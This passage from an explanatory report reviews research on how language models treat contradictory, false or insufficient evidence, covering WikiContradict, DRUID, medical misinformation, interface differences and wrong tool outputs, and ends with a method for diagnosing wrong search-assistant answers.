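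MisBench also linked shared wording to persuasiveness on single-fact questions, but its science-style passages with references were among the most misleading. Those passages were shown alone, whereas ConflictingQA's were shown with competing passages. A feature that leads a model to accept a passage on its own may not lead it to prefer that passage over another.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

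Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built *WikiContradict* from the warnings that Wikipedia's editors attach to inconsistent articles. They examined 261 warnings, confirmed 130, and wrote 253 questions whose answers depend on which of two passages the reader uses. One pair of passages disagrees about whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. In 36% of the questions, the contradiction is implicit. For example, to find the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* from one passage, the reader has to subtract 1,195 from 1,959.

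WikiContradict counts a reply as correct only if it gives both answers, makes clear that they conflict and favors neither. A reply with one answer is "partially correct". This rule makes sense if the reader has no reason to trust one passage more, but the *Lusitania* did have a definite number of survivors, and a reply that correctly identified the accurate passage would lose marks. The benchmark therefore tests whether models report a conflict rather than whether they prefer correct evidence.

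People graded replies to 48 of the questions, with and without an instruction to consider contradictions in the text. These are the shares of correct replies:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.3% | 10.4% |

The models typically used one passage and ignored the other. The instruction helped Llama-3-70B mainly with explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%, compared with a rise from 5.9% to 17.6% on implicit ones. GPT-4 improved by only two questions out of 48. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* found in 2026 that newer models also often fail to mention the conflict when a false passage contradicts what they learned in training.

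Asking directly for contradictions seemed to work much better. GPT-4 found and reasonably explained them in about 88% of the pairs, and Llama-3-70B in 77%. Hou and colleagues then edited the passages so that they agreed, a control that MisBench's detection test lacks. GPT-4 still reported contradictions in 56% of the edited pairs, and Llama-3-70B in 52%. Much of GPT-4's apparent skill therefore came from a tendency to report contradictions whether or not there were any.

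Swapping the passages barely changed the scores, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the order effects found in controlled tests, because the scoring can't detect the simplest order effect. A model that always repeats the first passage's answer is scored "partially correct" in both orders, even though its answer changes when the passages are swapped.

Other tests with real documents require the model to pick one side. In one part of *ConflictScore*, the model receives web documents and must choose between two options. The prompt warns about contradictions but tells the model to reply with only a letter. A model that described both sides would do well on WikiContradict but fail to give a valid answer here.

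### Search results for fact-checked claims

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of a claim and a passage. The researchers took 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources and, for each claim, collected the fact-checker's own summary and up to four passages from Google and Bing results. Two crowd workers judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

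About half of the passages were insufficient or took no clear position. Most controlled tests leave out this common case, where a page covers the right subject but does not settle the question. The best reply is then to say that the evidence is insufficient, unless the model has good reason to rely on its memory.

Hagström and colleagues also conclude that conflicts with memory are rare in search results, but their figures show only that such conflicts are less common there than in artificial datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's answers without evidence conflicted with 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID, compared with 97% of those in CounterFact, a set of short altered statements, and 71% of the refuting passages in Xie and colleagues' dataset. Insufficient passages don't count as conflicts, so the share across all of DRUID must be below 58% if refuting passages conflicted no more often than supporting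 ones.

To measure how much a passage influenced a model, the researchers compared the probabilities of three replies, "True", "False" and "None", before and after the model read it. They rescaled each change by the room available:

- if the probability rose, change = (after − before)/(1 − before)
- if it fell, change = (after − before)/before

The accumulated context usage score (ACU) is the average of the three rescaled changes, with the sign reversed for the two replies the passage does not support. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 0.3 to 0.65 while "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and "None" from 0.2 to 0.1. The rescaled changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ACU is 0.5. A score of 1 means all the probability shifted to the reply the passage supports, and a negative score means probability shifted away from that reply.

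In the two artificial datasets, supporting passages affected the models much more than refuting passages did, and the refuting passages often pushed the models in the wrong direction. In DRUID, refuting passages rarely had this reverse effect, and supporting passages had a smaller effect. The artificial text had therefore exaggerated both reactions, at least in the two small models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B.

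ACU treats the passage's position as correct even if the fact-checker's verdict contradicts it, so a model that follows a false passage gets a high score. Researchers could instead use the verdicts to sort the passages into correct and false ones, then compare how often a model follows each.

In DRUID, no single feature of a passage predicted its influence well. Similarity to the claim mattered little, which appears to conflict with ConflictingQA's results. However, DRUID kept only the top-ranked passages, which may have been too similar in relevance for a strong correlation to appear. It also measured the effect of one passage at a time, while ConflictingQA tested two conflicting passages together. ConflictingQA is better evidence that relevance can decide which of two passages a model follows, because it changed the relevance of pages directly.

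References to outside sources had little effect in either dataset. In DRUID, the models were more likely to follow refuting passages from fact-checking sites. They may have been responding to how these passages were written rather than to the reliability of the source, because fact-checkers tend to write bluntly and address the exact claim.

### False advice in medical notes

Some false statements appear in documents that are otherwise accurate. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models accept fabricated medical information in different kinds of text. They used real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. The study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to a commentary from the University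 of Nebraska Medical Center. The models came from families including GPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, and some had extra medical training.

Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases overall. The rate was almost 47% for discharge notes and about 9% for myths from Reddit. The most susceptible model had a rate of 63.6%. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

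Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, argues that a claim's wording matters more to these models than its truth. The gap between 47% and 9% is weak evidence for this, because the two kinds of text also differ in content. Popular health myths have often been publicly corrected, and the models may have seen those corrections in training. A recommendation made up for one patient's notes won't have been corrected this way, and the accurate text around it may make it look plausible. A fairer test would put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a social media post.

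The study did vary the framing of individual claims, presenting each one neutrally and with ten kinds of faulty argument, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that appeals to popularity (many people believe it, so it is true) cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, while appeals to authority raised it. These results fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favor institutions over social media users. They also suggest that some expressions of popular support make models less likely to accept a claim, although plain repetition had the opposite effect in that earlier study.

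Every claim was false, as in MisBench's detection test, so a model that rejected every medical recommendation would have scored perfectly. Adding correct recommendations to the same notes would show whether the cautious models could also tell correct recommendations from false ones.

### The same model through different interfaces

Most of these tests send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which gives software direct access to a model, but ordinary users mostly reach the same models through a website or app. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) compared the two kinds of access by asking models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of a claim that stretches accepted ideas about evolution into an argument against migration and ethnic mixing. As controls, they used a standard description of natural selection, which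 every model rated at 95 or above on average, and a discredited theory of inheritance, which every model rated at 5 or below.

The table gives the average ratings of the disputed claim in February 2026.

| Model | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 36.7 |
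| GPT-5.2 Chat | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Neither interface was consistently more skeptical. Grok 4.1 Fast's web replies were also inconsistent, which their average doesn't show. Thirteen were 0, one was 40 and one was 42. In November 2025, the same model had averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web.

Web ratings could also change quickly. Between two rounds of testing in late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's average on the web rose from 33.2 to 71.0, while its API average stayed at 24.8. Scarso and colleagues attribute the jump to an unannounced update. They had no access to the company's records, but the API score was stable, so the change was probably specific to the web version.

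Some models refused to give a rating. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs but gave a rating of 25 every time through the API. The paper argues that such refusals disappeared in the next release, but the evidence for Claude is incomplete. The researchers tested the next version, Opus 4.5, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. The next version they tested on the web was Opus 4.6, which gave a rating.

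These results show that an API score can be a poor guide to what users see, but they do not show whether a model prefers correct passages. The researchers supplied no passages, and they did not record whether the web versions searched or which pages they read. A search, a hidden instruction or a switch to another version of the model could each explain a gap between API and web results. The API tests also used temperature 0, which the researchers could not set on the websites, so temperature may explain some of the difference in variability.

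### Wrong output from a tool

Deployed systems also use the output of other programs, such as forecasts. In August 2026, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* tested how seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights handle a wrong forecast. Each model saw either 16 readings of a risk level, taken a minute apart, or a summary of them in words, and had to predict whether the next reading would be above 0.5. A forecasting tool that had supposedly analyzed the same readings gave the wrong answer every time.

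Every forecast was off by at least half of the 0-to-1 scale, since the true value was at least 0.35 from the threshold and the forecast was at least 0.15 from it on the other side. Even so, the Qwen3 and Gemma models' accuracy was often near zero when the forecast came after the readings, though they were almost always right without the forecast. They did much better when the readings came last.

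Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B resisted the forecasts more, but this may not reflect better judgment. The forecasts were numbers, and elsewhere in the study these two models relied more on text than on numbers. The study also had no cases in which the tool was right and the readings were misleading. Adding such cases would distinguish models that check a forecast against the readings from those that give tools little weight.

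The data are synthetic, so the error rates do not apply to real products. But a false tool output can cause the same kind of failure as a false web page, so anyone investigating a wrong answer has to consider both.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a search assistant tells a user in December 2026 that Argentina holds the men's World Cup. There are three main explanations:

1. The assistant did not find the correct page. It may have searched badly or not at all, as apparently happened when ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro.
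2. It found the report of Spain's win, but the model didn't use it and answered from memory.
3. It found both the report and the 2023 profile of the Argentine team, and the model preferred the profile.

The answer looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The first needs better search, the second needs a model that uses what it reads better, and the third needs a model that judges better between sources. Augenstein notes that researchers have usually studied finding evidence and using it separately, so we can learn little from their results about how the two interact.

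A list of search results is not enough to identify the cause. The software may find the right page but pass the model an extract that omits the key sentence. Investigators need the text that actually reached the model, and they should record:

- the user's question, any earlier conversation, the date, the interface and the exact model version
- the hidden instructions and settings, if the provider makes them available
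- whether a search ran, the search terms, and the ranked results with saved copies of the pages
- the extracts and tool outputs that reached the model, in order
- the full reply, including its citations
- the model's answers to the same question with no search, over several runs

People then need to label which answer each extract supports, or whether it supports none. With those labels, the record narrows down the cause:

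| Correct extract reached the model | False extract reached the model | Wrong answer matches | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Memory or neither source | Correct page not found |
| No | Yes | The false extract | Correct page not found, and the model accepted the false one |
| Yes | No | Memory or neither source | Correct page found but not used |
| Yes | Yes | The false extract but not memory | False page preferred |
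| Yes | Yes | Both the false extract and memory | Unclear without another test |

The World Cup example falls in the last row if the model's memory gives Argentina as the champion and the prompt also contains the 2023 profile. Investigators can rerun the saved prompt without the profile. If the model answers "Spain", the profile was influencing it. If it still answers "Argentina", the answer probably comes from memory. They should run both versions several times. For the first two rows, they can add the correct extract and see whether the answer improves.

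Single-passage tests with a false passage resemble the second row, and paired-passage tests resemble the last two. The third row matches tests where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. In ClashEval, models rarely kept their wrong answer from memory in such cases. Real systems may make this mistake more often, because a relevant page can be long or state the answer indirectly. In DRUID, Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to follow long refuting passages, and the models tested in WikiContradict did worse when they had to infer a contradiction.

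Outside researchers can rarely collect the whole record for a commercial assistant. Citations help, but they don't show everything the model read, and a cited page may not have determined the answer. Researchers can instead build their own system from a search engine and a model, as DRUID's researchers did for the search stage, but the result may differ from the product people use.

A complete record would also show which improvement is worth most. Let g be the share of questions for which a correct extract reaches the model, a its accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then:

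overall accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × b

If g is 0.7, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the system is right 69% of the time. If the model always answered correctly when it had a correct extract, this would rise to 76%. Raising g to 0.9 instead would give 83%, provided a and b stay the same. A paired-passage test can help estimate a but not g, because the researchers always supply the correct passage.
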